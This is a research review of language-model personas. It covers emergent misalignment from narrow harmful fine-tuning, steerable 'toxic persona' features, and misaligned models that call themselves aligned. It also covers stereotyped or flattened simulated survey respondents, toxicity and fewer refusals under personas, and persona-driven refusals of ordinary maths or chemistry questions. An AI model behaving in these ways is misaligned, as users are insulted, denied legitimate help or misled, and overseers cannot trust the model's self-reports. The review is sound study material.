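Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. A judge model rated 17% to 35% of the answers as misaligned. For models trained on sound answers in the same fields, the rate was at most 0.4%.

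Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to ethics. But in all four models, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to break a chatbot's restrictions became stronger. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker.

Some of these features can cause misalignment. One in Gemma 3 27B is normally active when a user asks for an "evil" or "uncensored" chatbot. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than the harmful training had. Suppressing another feature in misaligned versions of Gemma 2 cut the share of misaligned answers to about 1%. Only a fifth of the features chosen for testing could produce misalignment, but randomly chosen ones almost never did.

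*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had reported a similar "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. It also found that a little further training on harmless data, even data unrelated to ethics, could reverse the misalignment. That fits the idea that the training that caused the misalignment brought out a character the model had already learned.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of that character. The documents that most strongly activated the harmful features were about villains, domination and destructive power. Training on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This may be because the answers came from the assistant's side of a conversation, or because something about machine-written text matters. The experiment doesn't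 separate these two explanations.

The resulting character is not always consistent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that some misaligned models often gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned and rejected their own harmful output when shown it. Other models described themselves in ways that matched their behaviour. The pattern depended on the subject of the training data. Asking a model to describe itself is therefore an unreliable test for misalignment.

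The training may also damage the model's general ability to play characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes between the assistant shifting toward harmful characters and the characters losing their differences from one another. It proposes training a model on harmful data while making it preserve the answers it would give under other personas. If the assistant still turned malicious, its shift would not depend on the characters losing their differences. Sturgeon and colleagues found that misalignment also changed more than character. They compared an aligned and a misaligned version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the directions that separate true from false statements in the two versions had a cosine of only about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same direction.

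### The persona selection model and its critics

Anthropic's persona selection model is the best-known attempt to explain these results together. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines one character out of many, and they add a rule for predicting the effects of training. Training on a particular answer to a question should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

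Roughly, training then works like an update of probabilities:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose the assistant starts with a 1% chance of being malicious, a 20% chance of being careless and a 79% chance of being competent and honest. Suppose also that a malicious character would write a given security flaw 50% of the time, a careless one 25% of the time, and a competent and honest one 1% of the time. After one flawed answer, the chances become about 8% malicious, 79% careless and 13% competent and honest. Carelessness is the most likely explanation, but malice is now eight times as likely as before, and a malicious character behaves badly in many other situations too.

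The best evidence for this is inoculation prompting. If the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, because writing it is now a sign of obedience rather than malice. In a harmless example of narrow training having broad effects, models trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states.

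One critic in the online discussion of the essay objected that the theory would have explained the opposite results equally well. The critic argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so a model that stayed friendly would also have fit the theory. Marks and colleagues replied that the training examples contained flagrant flaws inserted for no reason, and that the theory only requires malice to become more common than before training. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

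The reply defends the direction of the effect, but the critic is right that the theory gives little idea of its size. The outcome depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which nobody knows for a real model. The theory can also be made to fit awkward results after the fact. For example, if a misaligned model describes itself as aligned, it can be explained as either a muddled character or a lying one.

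Another difficulty is that post-training also affects text outside the assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message that announced a coin flip but stopped before the result. The task would be a sum about dice if the coin landed heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. The base model showed no preference across many such tests. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text.

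A broader objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Some commenters expect that, with enough of it, the assistant will stop resembling any character in the pretraining text. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. No superintelligence appears in the training data, so the model would have to extrapolate, and its values might not develop as a person's would. One reply was that traits reinforced throughout training would probably persist as the model grew more capable.

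Marks and colleagues say they did not notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression, and they leave open whether the theory will stay useful. The map of the Assistant Axis is not evidence either way, because two of its three models had not been through reasoning training of this kind, and Lu and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of the third, Qwen.

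## Do personas portray the people they name, or stereotypes of them?

Language models learn from what people write about themselves and what others write about them. A model playing a liberal or a blind person may therefore reproduce outsiders' views of the group rather than its members' own. In an early test of this, Liu and colleagues (2024) used personas whose traits rarely occur together.

### Liberals who want a bigger army

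The team used Pew surveys of American adults to compare three pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, Black and White people, and women and men. For each pair, they chose the 20 stances on which the two groups' answers differed most. A persona was congruous if belonging to its group made its stance more likely, and incongruous if it made the stance less likely, as with a liberal who supports more military spending. For comparison, the models also argued for each stance with no group attached. The table shows the percentage of statements that supported the assigned stance, averaged over seven models.

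| Topic | Stance alone | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Models score an average of 9.7 percentage points lower on incongruous personas than on congruous ones. Adding a group that fits the stance made almost no difference to the score, while adding one that clashes with it lowered the score. The prompt stated the stance outright, so the models did not lack information. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models overgeneralised from the group label, sometimes arguing for the group's usual view against their instructions.

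Such combinations of views are common. Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. If a planner simulates 1,000 such Americans, about 445 should have a view of the kind that the models were worse at expressing. The resulting errors would not cancel out, because each one moves a simulated person toward their own side's usual position.

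Preference training made the models easier to steer. Among models built on Llama 2, those trained only on example answers supported the assigned stance 81.1% of the time, while those also trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences did so 90.3% of the time. The gains were larger for stances associated with liberals and women than for those associated with conservatives and men.

The more steerable models also portrayed personas more narrowly. They had lower semantic diversity, which is the average difference in meaning between two statements from the same persona. Within the Llama 2 family, diversity was 22% to 32% lower after reinforcement learning than after training on examples alone. The largest drop, 58.2%, was in GPT-3.5, but preference training may not explain all of it because GPT-3.5 is a different model from Llama 2.

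### A thousand personas in a few clusters

All seven of those models are long out of date, and the test covered one persona at a time, so it couldn't show persona collapse, which is visible only in a whole population. To study collapse, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and medical history, and kept the 1,144 personas that were complete and consistent.

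Eight models, most with 4 to 32 billion parameters, played every persona. They filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, rated 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves three times. The team compared the personality answers with those of 2,058 real Americans.

One person's 44 answers can be treated as a point in a space with 44 dimensions, so that people who answer alike lie close together. Xiao and colleagues describe the resulting cloud of points with three measures:

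- Coverage is how much of the human cloud the personas reach. The team draws a sphere around each real person, just large enough to take in a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona.
- Uniformity is how evenly the personas spread out. It compares the distance from a random spot to the nearest persona with the distance from one persona to the next. In an evenly scattered crowd the two are similar and the score is about 0.5. In a clustered crowd, most random spots are far from everyone while each persona has a close neighbour, and the score approaches 1.
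- Complexity is the number of independent ways in which neighbouring personas differ. It depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If people stand along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number within reach, but if they stand across a field, it quadruples the number.

The table shows six of the eight models. Its last two columns concern how closely the personas followed their assigned traits.

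| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Persona fidelity | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

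No model resembled the human population on all three measures. Qwen3-4B reached 80% of the human neighbourhoods, but its personas differed in only about half as many ways as people do. CoSER-Llama-8B used only the answers 1, 3 and 5, and chose 3 for 84% of items. MiniMax-M2-Her produced a varied and evenly spread population that hardly overlapped with the human one. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped.

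Xiao and colleagues used random combinations of attributes as a stress test, not as a sample of Americans, so there is no reason to expect those personas' answers to fill the same space as real people's. But Qwen3-32B's answers also broke into separate clusters when it played personas based on the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, whose own answers had spread evenly.

Training for role-play made the problem worse. Llama 3.1 8B's coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 after further training on literary characters, which produced CoSER-Llama-8B. Qwen3-32B's coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after similar training, and was 0.38 in HER-32B, a version also trained with reinforcement learning. The results may not carry over to the largest commercial models, which the team did not test.

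### What a Cohen's d of 6 means

The persona descriptions set each personality trait at low, neutral or high. Xiao and colleagues measure persona fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned level and the persona's questionnaire score. The five models above 0.9 followed their descriptions most closely, and they also exaggerated the traits most. The measure of exaggeration is Cohen's d:

d = (mean score of high personas − mean score of low personas) / standard deviation within the groups

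In studies of human personality, the difference between two groups usually has a d of 0.1 to 0.5, and a d of 2 counts as huge. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, two groups overlap by about 80% at a d of 0.5 and about 32% at a d of 2. At a d of 6, they overlap by 0.3%, and a randomly chosen low persona would score higher than a randomly chosen high one about once in 90,000 tries.

The five models had d values from 7.7 to 13.7. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the two averages can be at most 4 points apart. A d of 13.7 therefore means that the standard deviation within a group is at most 0.29 points. The "highly extraverted" personas get nearly the same extraversion score, whatever else their descriptions contain.

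The comparison with ordinary human groups is somewhat unfair, because nobody selected those groups for the trait. If we sorted real people by extraversion score and the scores followed a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds would differ by a d of about 4.1. By that standard, the five models exaggerate by a factor of about two to three, which is still a large distortion.

Part of the conflict between persona fidelity and population diversity comes from the fidelity measure itself. A rank correlation is highest when no "neutral" persona ever scores above a "high" one. With three equally common levels, its maximum is about 0.94, which is what Qwen3-32B scored. A population with a d of 2, already huge by human standards, would score only about 0.6. A planner who chose the model with the best fidelity score would therefore get an unnaturally polarised town. (Zhou and colleagues' finding that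 the more responsive version of a model often fitted survey answers worse is in line with this.)

Choosing a model with low fidelity doesn't solve the problem either. MiniMax-M2-Her hardly followed the assigned traits, and its population of personas was the least human-like of all.

### When assigned politics makes no difference

The result was very different on the moral scenarios. In every model, a persona's assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in its ratings, so the ratings did not divide along political lines. In one example, Qwen3-32B gave the same neutral rating on a sensitive question for two personas with quite different profiles. On 17 of the 131 scenarios, Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas.

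A model can therefore collapse personas by reducing a conservative to a stereotype, or by ignoring the conservatism and giving everyone the same answer. Which one happens depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most clustered model on the personality questionnaire, used the widest range of ratings on the moral scenarios. The team had no human answers to these scenarios, so they can't rule out that ideology explains little of the variation among real people too.

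The models also often left some attributes out of the self-introductions. On average, they mentioned a persona's gender 89% of the time and its country 86%, but its politics 57%, its age 30% and its social class only 23%.

### Does a longer description help?

Describing personas in more detail, a natural remedy for stereotyping, can make a model represent them as more alike. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added attributes such as education, decision style and background. After each addition, it measured how far apart the personas were in the model's internal activity. The average distance shrank by 54% to 59% in three post-trained models. It also shrank in base models, but by less. For the largest Qwen model, the drop was about 35% before post-training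 and 59% after it.

Personas could become more alike inside the model and still give different answers, so tests of behaviour matter more. In one test, personas predicted whether companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time. Those with detailed customer profiles were right 52.7% of the time when a language model had written the profiles and 50.7% when experts had defined them, hardly better than a coin toss. The profiles may have described the wrong customers, in which case even perfect role-play would have failed.

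A second test used pairs of groups that disagree strongly in real life and compared the size of each real disagreement with the size of the simulated one. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. Including only strong disagreements reduces the variation in the data, which tends to lower correlations. Even so, the models often gave similar answers for groups that differ sharply. Combining political identity or income with other attributes was especially likely to make results worse, while education and gender were more stable.

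Detail in a persona seems to help when it is evidence about the question being asked, as a person's own past ratings were in Sorensen's dissertation. A hobby or a decision style provides much less evidence, and Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found only small differences between several ways of describing five real office workers in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*.

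### Personas that are too clever

People also differ in cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first answer. Psychologists measure it with questions such as how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27 cubic feet before realising that a hole contains no dirt. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave two four-question tests of this kind to 473 adults and to personas played by four recent models. The persona descriptions stated a level of reflection from 0 to 4.

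When personas answered questionnaires about their own personality, their answers closely matched the assigned traits. On the reflection tests, every persona that Claude Sonnet 4.6 played got full marks, including those that were supposed to be unreflective. With the other three models, 49% to 85% of personas got full marks, compared with under 10% of people.

Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to matching people. On the older of the two tests, it gave the tempting wrong answer 33.3% of the time, exactly the human rate after an adjustment for people who had seen the questions before. But its scores were distributed differently from people's. Half of its personas got everything right, and most of the others got almost everything wrong. Only 20% scored 2 or 3 out of 4, compared with 73% of people.

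When the researchers turned off Claude Sonnet 5's step-by-step thinking, most of its human-like mistakes disappeared. The model apparently needs that thinking to imitate mistakes that people make because they answer too quickly.

The personas' decisions were also too uniform. In two written scenarios, about a restaurant booking and a medicine, each model's personas showed at least 8 of 15 behaviours more often than people did, by 20 percentage points or more. For example, they consulted regulators and appealed to fairness or loyalty far more often. The personas may be caricaturing a thoughtful person, or giving the default assistant's advice. They consulted regulators more often when they were assigned a higher level of reflection, so a fixed assistant habit can't be the whole explanation.

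### Speaking for a group

A persona that matches a group's average answers could still misrepresent the group by sounding like an outsider's idea of it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, call this misportrayal and trace it to the training data. People seldom state their own race or disability when they write, so someone outside the group may well have written a text that uses a label such as "blind person".

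The researchers recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as members of a group they did not belong to. The researchers then had four models play the same identities and used six measures of similarity for each model to check which set of human answers the models' answers were closer to.

When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The result for White people supports the explanation from training data, since White people seldom mention their own race and others mention it more often. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether messages were offensive, because the persona hardly changed those answers. In a typical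 misportrayal, a persona with impaired vision began its opinion on immigration with "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the border, although blind people have views on immigration that have nothing to do with their eyesight.

Wang and colleagues also found flattening, the loss of differences within a group. They sorted each group's 100 answers to a question into five categories, and the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually fell into only three. The models tended to describe non-binary life as a struggle with people ignoring one's pronouns, whereas real participants pointed out that not everyone uses the same pronouns. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. Using names instead of explicit identity labels reduced misportrayal somewhat. A typical Black American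 name, for example, usually produced answers closer to those of Black participants than a label did.

Their moral objection would apply even to an accurate model. Outsiders have often spoken for disabled people, for instance by testing products on blindfolded sighted people instead of blind people, and simulated respondents make it easier to leave disabled people out.

Those models date from 2023, but Wang and colleagues predicted that newer ones would not easily overcome the problem. For flattening, the evidence supports them. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 played a "digital twin" of each person in three surveys. The method should have favoured variety, because every twin had a detailed profile and answered separately. Over nearly 300 questions, the results were off by an average of 12 percentage points, and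 common views within a group became almost universal:

| Group and view | Real people | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 43% | 97% |
| Republicans with a favourable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |
| Democrats who think billionaires are bad for the country | 45% | 86% |

Understating the variety of opinion within a group can thus turn it into a stereotype. If nearly every simulated Republican holds the typical Republican view and nearly every simulated Democrat the typical Democratic one, the parties look further apart than they are. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, confirm that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups. Minority opinions often vanished. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026),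 47% of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the real respondents.

The distortion also depends on the model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compared models on a subset of questions. GPT-5.1 estimated that 100% of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country, while Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 70%, close to the actual 69%. But Claude's estimate was about 30 points too low on whether the country's big problems have clear solutions, and GPT-5.1's was nearly right.

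### Are simulated people good enough for a pilot study?

Wang and colleagues accept that simulated respondents may be justified when they supplement people instead of replacing them, as in pilot studies, which are small trial runs before the main survey. According to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), the purposes of a pilot include checking that answers vary, refining ambiguous wording and working out how many respondents the survey needs. The argument for using simulated respondents at this stage is that mistakes do little harm, because real people will answer the final questions.

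In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested part of this defence. They built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area from real people's answers to 258 questions in 2025. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 new questions planned for the 2026 survey. The team registered its predictions before anyone answered that survey, so the model could not have memorised the results.

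They tested whether the model could rank the questions, for example from highest average answer to lowest. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's ranking and the real one. It also gives the correlation between two random halves of the real respondents, which is roughly the highest any prediction could reach.

| Ranking of questions by | Simulated residents | Two halves of real residents |
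|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black–White difference | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time–unemployed difference | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.08 | 0.35 |

These results are good support for using simulated people to guess which questions will get high or low answers and which will separate city from county residents. The simulations did not fail on race in the way a simple theory of stereotyping would predict. They did fail that way on politics, although conservatives and liberals differed so little on these local questions that even the ranking from real people's answers was unreliable.

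The simulation was much worse at predicting variation, which is one of the main things a pilot is meant to measure. The average variance of the simulated answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real ones. The sample needed to detect a difference of a given size is proportional to the variance, so a researcher who relied on the simulation would recruit only about 60% of the people required. The distribution of simulated answers also differed detectably from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones.

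Simulated answers are also a poor check on question wording. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) points out that if people misread a question, a pilot that predicts their answers only predicts the results of a misread question. The paper's system instead examines simulated respondents' written reasoning for signs that different groups would understand the question differently.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly distinguishes using simulations to decide which ideas to test on people from treating the results as evidence about people. Bafna and colleagues propose the first, more cautious use, in which simulated respondents help shorten a list of possible questions and researchers then test the remaining ones with real people.

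Even this use can do harm, because researchers won't ask real people the questions they drop based on the simulation. Suppose shop owners are deeply divided over a car ban, but the simulated owners all oppose it. A researcher who wants questions that divide people would drop that one from the survey and wouldn't learn that the real owners disagree with each other.

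## Does a persona bring bias and toxicity into the answers?

Stereotyped personas can mislead researchers about what people think. In other uses they affect people more directly, because a model in character may insult a religious group, fail a chemistry question or refuse a harmless request when the default assistant would not. A persona can lead to such answers in three ways, which need different remedies.

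### Three routes to a biased answer

The model may faithfully portray a biased person. If a history student asks to question a segregationist senator from the 1950s, an accurate portrayal has to include racist arguments.

The bias may instead come from the model's own stereotype of the persona's group. For example, a model given the persona of a wheelchair user might answer an algebra question by saying that a disabled person can't do algebra, even though the persona's description contains no such claim.

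A persona can also make the assistant less restrained than it is by default. The assistant would probably decline to say something nasty about a neighbouring country, but it might comply if told to answer as a cheerful baker, even though that persona doesn't imply a dislike of foreigners.

Comparing personas helps to separate these routes. When the model portrays characters faithfully, a tyrant is hateful but a kind person stays polite. Stereotypes appear when the persona's description names a group, even one irrelevant to the task. If the assistant has become less restrained, even bland characters are more likely to insult people, and the targets are much the same whichever character is speaking. The routes often combine, since a villain's insults require both a hateful character and a model that will voice it.

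### Ninety personas in GPT-3.5

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, tested 90 personas on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used the system prompt to tell the model to speak exactly like each persona. Sixty-nine personas were historical figures, twelve were ordinary names from six countries, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person". The researchers asked each persona to say something, usually something bad, about a list of subjects that included countries, religions, professions and everyday activities such as singing. They also had each persona complete 2,000 unfinished passages, for a total of over half a million outputs.

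Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers also recorded how often the model answered instead of refusing.

| Persona | Mean toxicity | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
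| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The extreme results are consistent with faithful portrayal. The persona "a bad person" specifies no trait except badness, so a polite answer would be out of character. The higher the probability an older OpenAI model assigned to a persona being bad, the more toxic that persona's answers tended to be, with a correlation of 0.7.

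The results in the middle of the table look more like reduced restraint. Business figures were hardly more toxic than the default assistant, but the model answered four times as often when it played them. It also agreed to nearly three times as many requests when it played "a normal person" as it did without a persona, though a normal person has no obvious wish to disparage a foreign country.

When a model plays a real person, a toxic answer may not be faithful to that person. Answers given as Richard Nixon had an average toxicity of 0.35 and those given as Jawaharlal Nehru 0.14, but nobody compared them with what either man said. An answer given as Muhammad Ali mocked people who scroll through Instagram for a living. Its style resembled Ali's famous trash talk, but the opinion was probably made up. Deshpande and colleagues point out that such answers may defame the person portrayed.

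Some groups drew more abuse than others whatever the persona. Average toxicity across all personas was 0.29 in answers about Northern Europeans and 0.10 in answers about Africans. Answers about men and non-binary people were more toxic than answers about women. This pattern must come largely from the model, because the 90 personas had little else in common. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the human feedback used in post-training was uneven, so the model learned to avoid insults toward some groups better than toward others. Portrayal may explain why dictator personas were especially harsh about countries associated with colonial powers.

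### How much the test itself added

The main results come from prompts that asked for something bad. Average toxicity across the personas was 0.28 for "something bad" and 0.17 when the request was only to "say something" about a subject. More than 8% of the answers to the neutral request scored above 0.5, which Deshpande and colleagues consider a danger to users who never asked for abuse. But seven of the 90 personas, or nearly 8%, were people described as bad, hateful, nasty or similar, and they could account for many of those high-scoring answers.

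The researchers also sampled five outputs for each combination of persona and subject and reported the most toxic one. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, a single answer would average 0.30 and the most toxic of five would average 0.50. A persona that refuses less often has more chances to produce a very toxic answer. With no persona, the model answered fewer than one of five requests on average, while as "a bad person" it answered nearly all five. The gap between 0.11 and 0.62 therefore reflects both fewer refusals and more toxic answers.

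The sampling can't explain the whole effect, though. The researchers took only one output for each unfinished passage, and average toxicity still rose from 0.09 without a persona to 0.42 for "a bad person".

Toxicity also differs from bias. A rant against slow pedestrians in the voice of the journalist Andrew Breitbart scored 0.64 for toxicity, higher than the average for "a bad person", although it insulted no social group. A polite answer that assumes immigrants are uneducated might score close to zero.

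### Chinese models from 2025

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, ran a close repeat of the experiment in Chinese on four newer models: Qwen-Turbo, Ernie-4.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They reused most of the personas, asked about 240 social groups and collected over 1.4 million outputs. For each request and group, they divided the toxicity with a persona by the toxicity without one:

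r = toxicity (persona) / toxicity (no persona)

Negative personas raised toxicity in all four models, but by very different amounts. The median toxicity ratio was about 9.4 when Qwen played "a hateful person" and the prompt asked for something toxic. It exceeded 10 for "a nasty person" in DeepSeek. In Hunyuan, it usually stayed between 1 and 1.3, even for strongly negative personas. Hunyuan also refused the most requests.

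The largest ratio, more than 40, came from Ernie playing "a dreadful person" on prompts that asked for something good. Ernie's toxicity without a persona was close to zero, which inflates the ratio. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.40 is fortyfold, but a larger rise from 0.10 to 0.60 is only sixfold. The result still matters because the request was friendly and the persona alone changed the tone.

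Refusals were less dependable than a single test would suggest. Over ten repetitions of the same prompts, Qwen's refusal rate fell from about 30% to below 20%, and Hunyuan's from nearly 50% to a little over 30%. Each request was separate, so earlier attempts could not have influenced later ones. The rates probably fell because a prompt counted as refused only if the model refused it on every attempt. Even so, a persistent user can often get an answer by asking again.

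The models also refused female personas more often than male ones wherever the difference was statistically significant. Faithful portrayal can't easily explain that, because a character's gender doesn't affect whether their insult is acceptable.

### A disabled persona that can't do algebra

A persona can make a model less competent as well as ruder. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 with 19 personas, each defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics. The model answered 24 sets of questions as each persona, on subjects from college physics and law to programming and moral judgment. For comparison, it also answered as "a human", which gave the same accuracy as using no persona.

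In the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 80% of the personas did worse than "a human" on at least one dataset. That count alone is weak evidence, because a persona with no effect would show at least one significant drop nearly half the time over 24 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold. The size and consistency of the drops are much more convincing. The physically disabled persona was on average 33% less accurate than the able-bodied one, in relative terms, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. The religious persona was 69% less accurate than "a human" in college chemistry. The Trump supporter persona did 27% worse than the Obama supporter persona on moral scenarios.

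Many of the errors were refusals that cited the persona's identity. In one, the model wrote, "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform complex mathematical calculations". Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% for personas defined by race, gender or politics.

The rest were ordinary mistakes, which also varied with the persona. On college mathematics questions that both personas tried to answer, the Trump supporter was 39% less accurate than the Obama supporter. Such errors are harder to notice because the model gives a worked solution and doesn't mention the persona's politics.

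### Why this isn't fidelity

One of the instructions told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". Under that instruction, a model playing a young child should hold back formal algebra, because age limits what a child has learned. But a physical disability doesn't limit what an adult knows about world history. The description leaves the person's education open, so a faithful performance would have to reflect the range of disabled people, which includes historians and mathematicians.

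The researchers also tested the persona "an average human", and some other personas did worse. This would be faithful role-play only if disabled people as a group knew much less than the average person. When asked directly, GPT-3.5's answer was that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

Real groups differ in average education, which might make a gap of a few points realistic, but that doesn't justify refusing to do chemistry on the grounds that religious people concern themselves with faith. It doesn't explain why the atheist persona did badly too. When asked about the concept of an absolute poverty line, that persona declined because it did not believe in a line drawn by a higher power. The model seems to have treated the persona's label as the subject of every question.

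Results from combined personas support this reading. A persona who was both disabled and religious did better than a persona who was only one of these, but it should have done worst if the model had simply rated both groups as less able. Gupta and colleagues suggest that each label weakened the other's effect on questions where only one of them caused trouble.

### Telling the model not to stereotype

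An obvious remedy is to add an instruction against bias. Gupta and colleagues tested several such instructions on two pairs of personas, with four subjects for each pair. The table shows the average relative gap in accuracy.

| Added instruction | Disabled below able-bodied | Religious below atheist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48% | 51% |
| Make no stereotypical assumptions | 35% | 40% |
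| Treat the role as equal to any human in competence | 25% | 59% |
| Name a fitting profession | 6% | 1% |

They conclude that the general instructions had little or no effect. That is slightly too harsh, since telling the model to treat the persona as any human's equal nearly halved the gap for disability. But the same instruction widened the gap for religion, so a developer could not rely on it.

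Naming a profession worked much better. The model answered law questions as "a physically-disabled lawyer" almost as well as it did as an able-bodied one. This makes sense if the model had been using a stereotype to fill in a detail that the profession now supplies. The method requires the developer to know in advance what the user will ask, which is possible for a legal helpline but not for a general chatbot. A vaguer version, in which the persona is "an expert in the subject", reduced the religious gap to about 20% but left the disability gap at about 50%.

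*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) studied a related task, in which the model invents people instead of playing them. It had 12 models create 120,000 personas and measured how strongly traits such as sexual orientation and occupation were associated. Prompts alone were again too weak to reduce the bias enough. Newer models were not reliably less biased, with GPT-5 among the most biased and GPT-4 among the least.

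Liu and colleagues tried a different approach with Qwen. A second model read each draft and suggested changes until the answer was acceptable, which substantially reduced the toxicity of the 1,000 worst cases. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because a model that tries again after one of its worst outputs tends to produce a milder one. The approach's advantages are that it needs no retraining and checks the actual answer.

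### Reasoning in later models

Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo, where 5 of 12 personas (42%) differed significantly from "a human" in overall accuracy. The gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas was far smaller than in GPT-3.5. The 42% is not strictly comparable with the earlier 80%, because this test used fewer personas, one wording and a single run. In the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, all 12 personas did significantly worse than "a human", so a newer model was not always better.

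Those models are now three years old, and later studies have not repeated the full test. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) tested a different effect of the same kind of persona on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Two copies of a model discussed a graduate-level science question or a debatable claim, and only one copy had a persona. The researchers wrote the opening answers in advance and kept them the same for every persona, so only the persona label changed. They counted how often the copy without a persona changed its answer.

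On average, the most and least trusted personas differed by 6.7 percentage points. The models tended to trust men and White people less. In the debates, GPT-4o adopted a White persona's view 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 points less often than for any other race. When both copies had personas, each was more likely to adopt the other's view if their personas shared an identity.

This runs against the usual prejudice, as did GPT-3.5's abuse of Northern Europeans. Li and colleagues compare it to public distrust of elites. Alternatively, post-training may make models more careful about slighting some groups than others, but the experiment did not test this. Either way, a team of AI agents with demographic personas may settle on an answer partly because of who appears to have proposed it.

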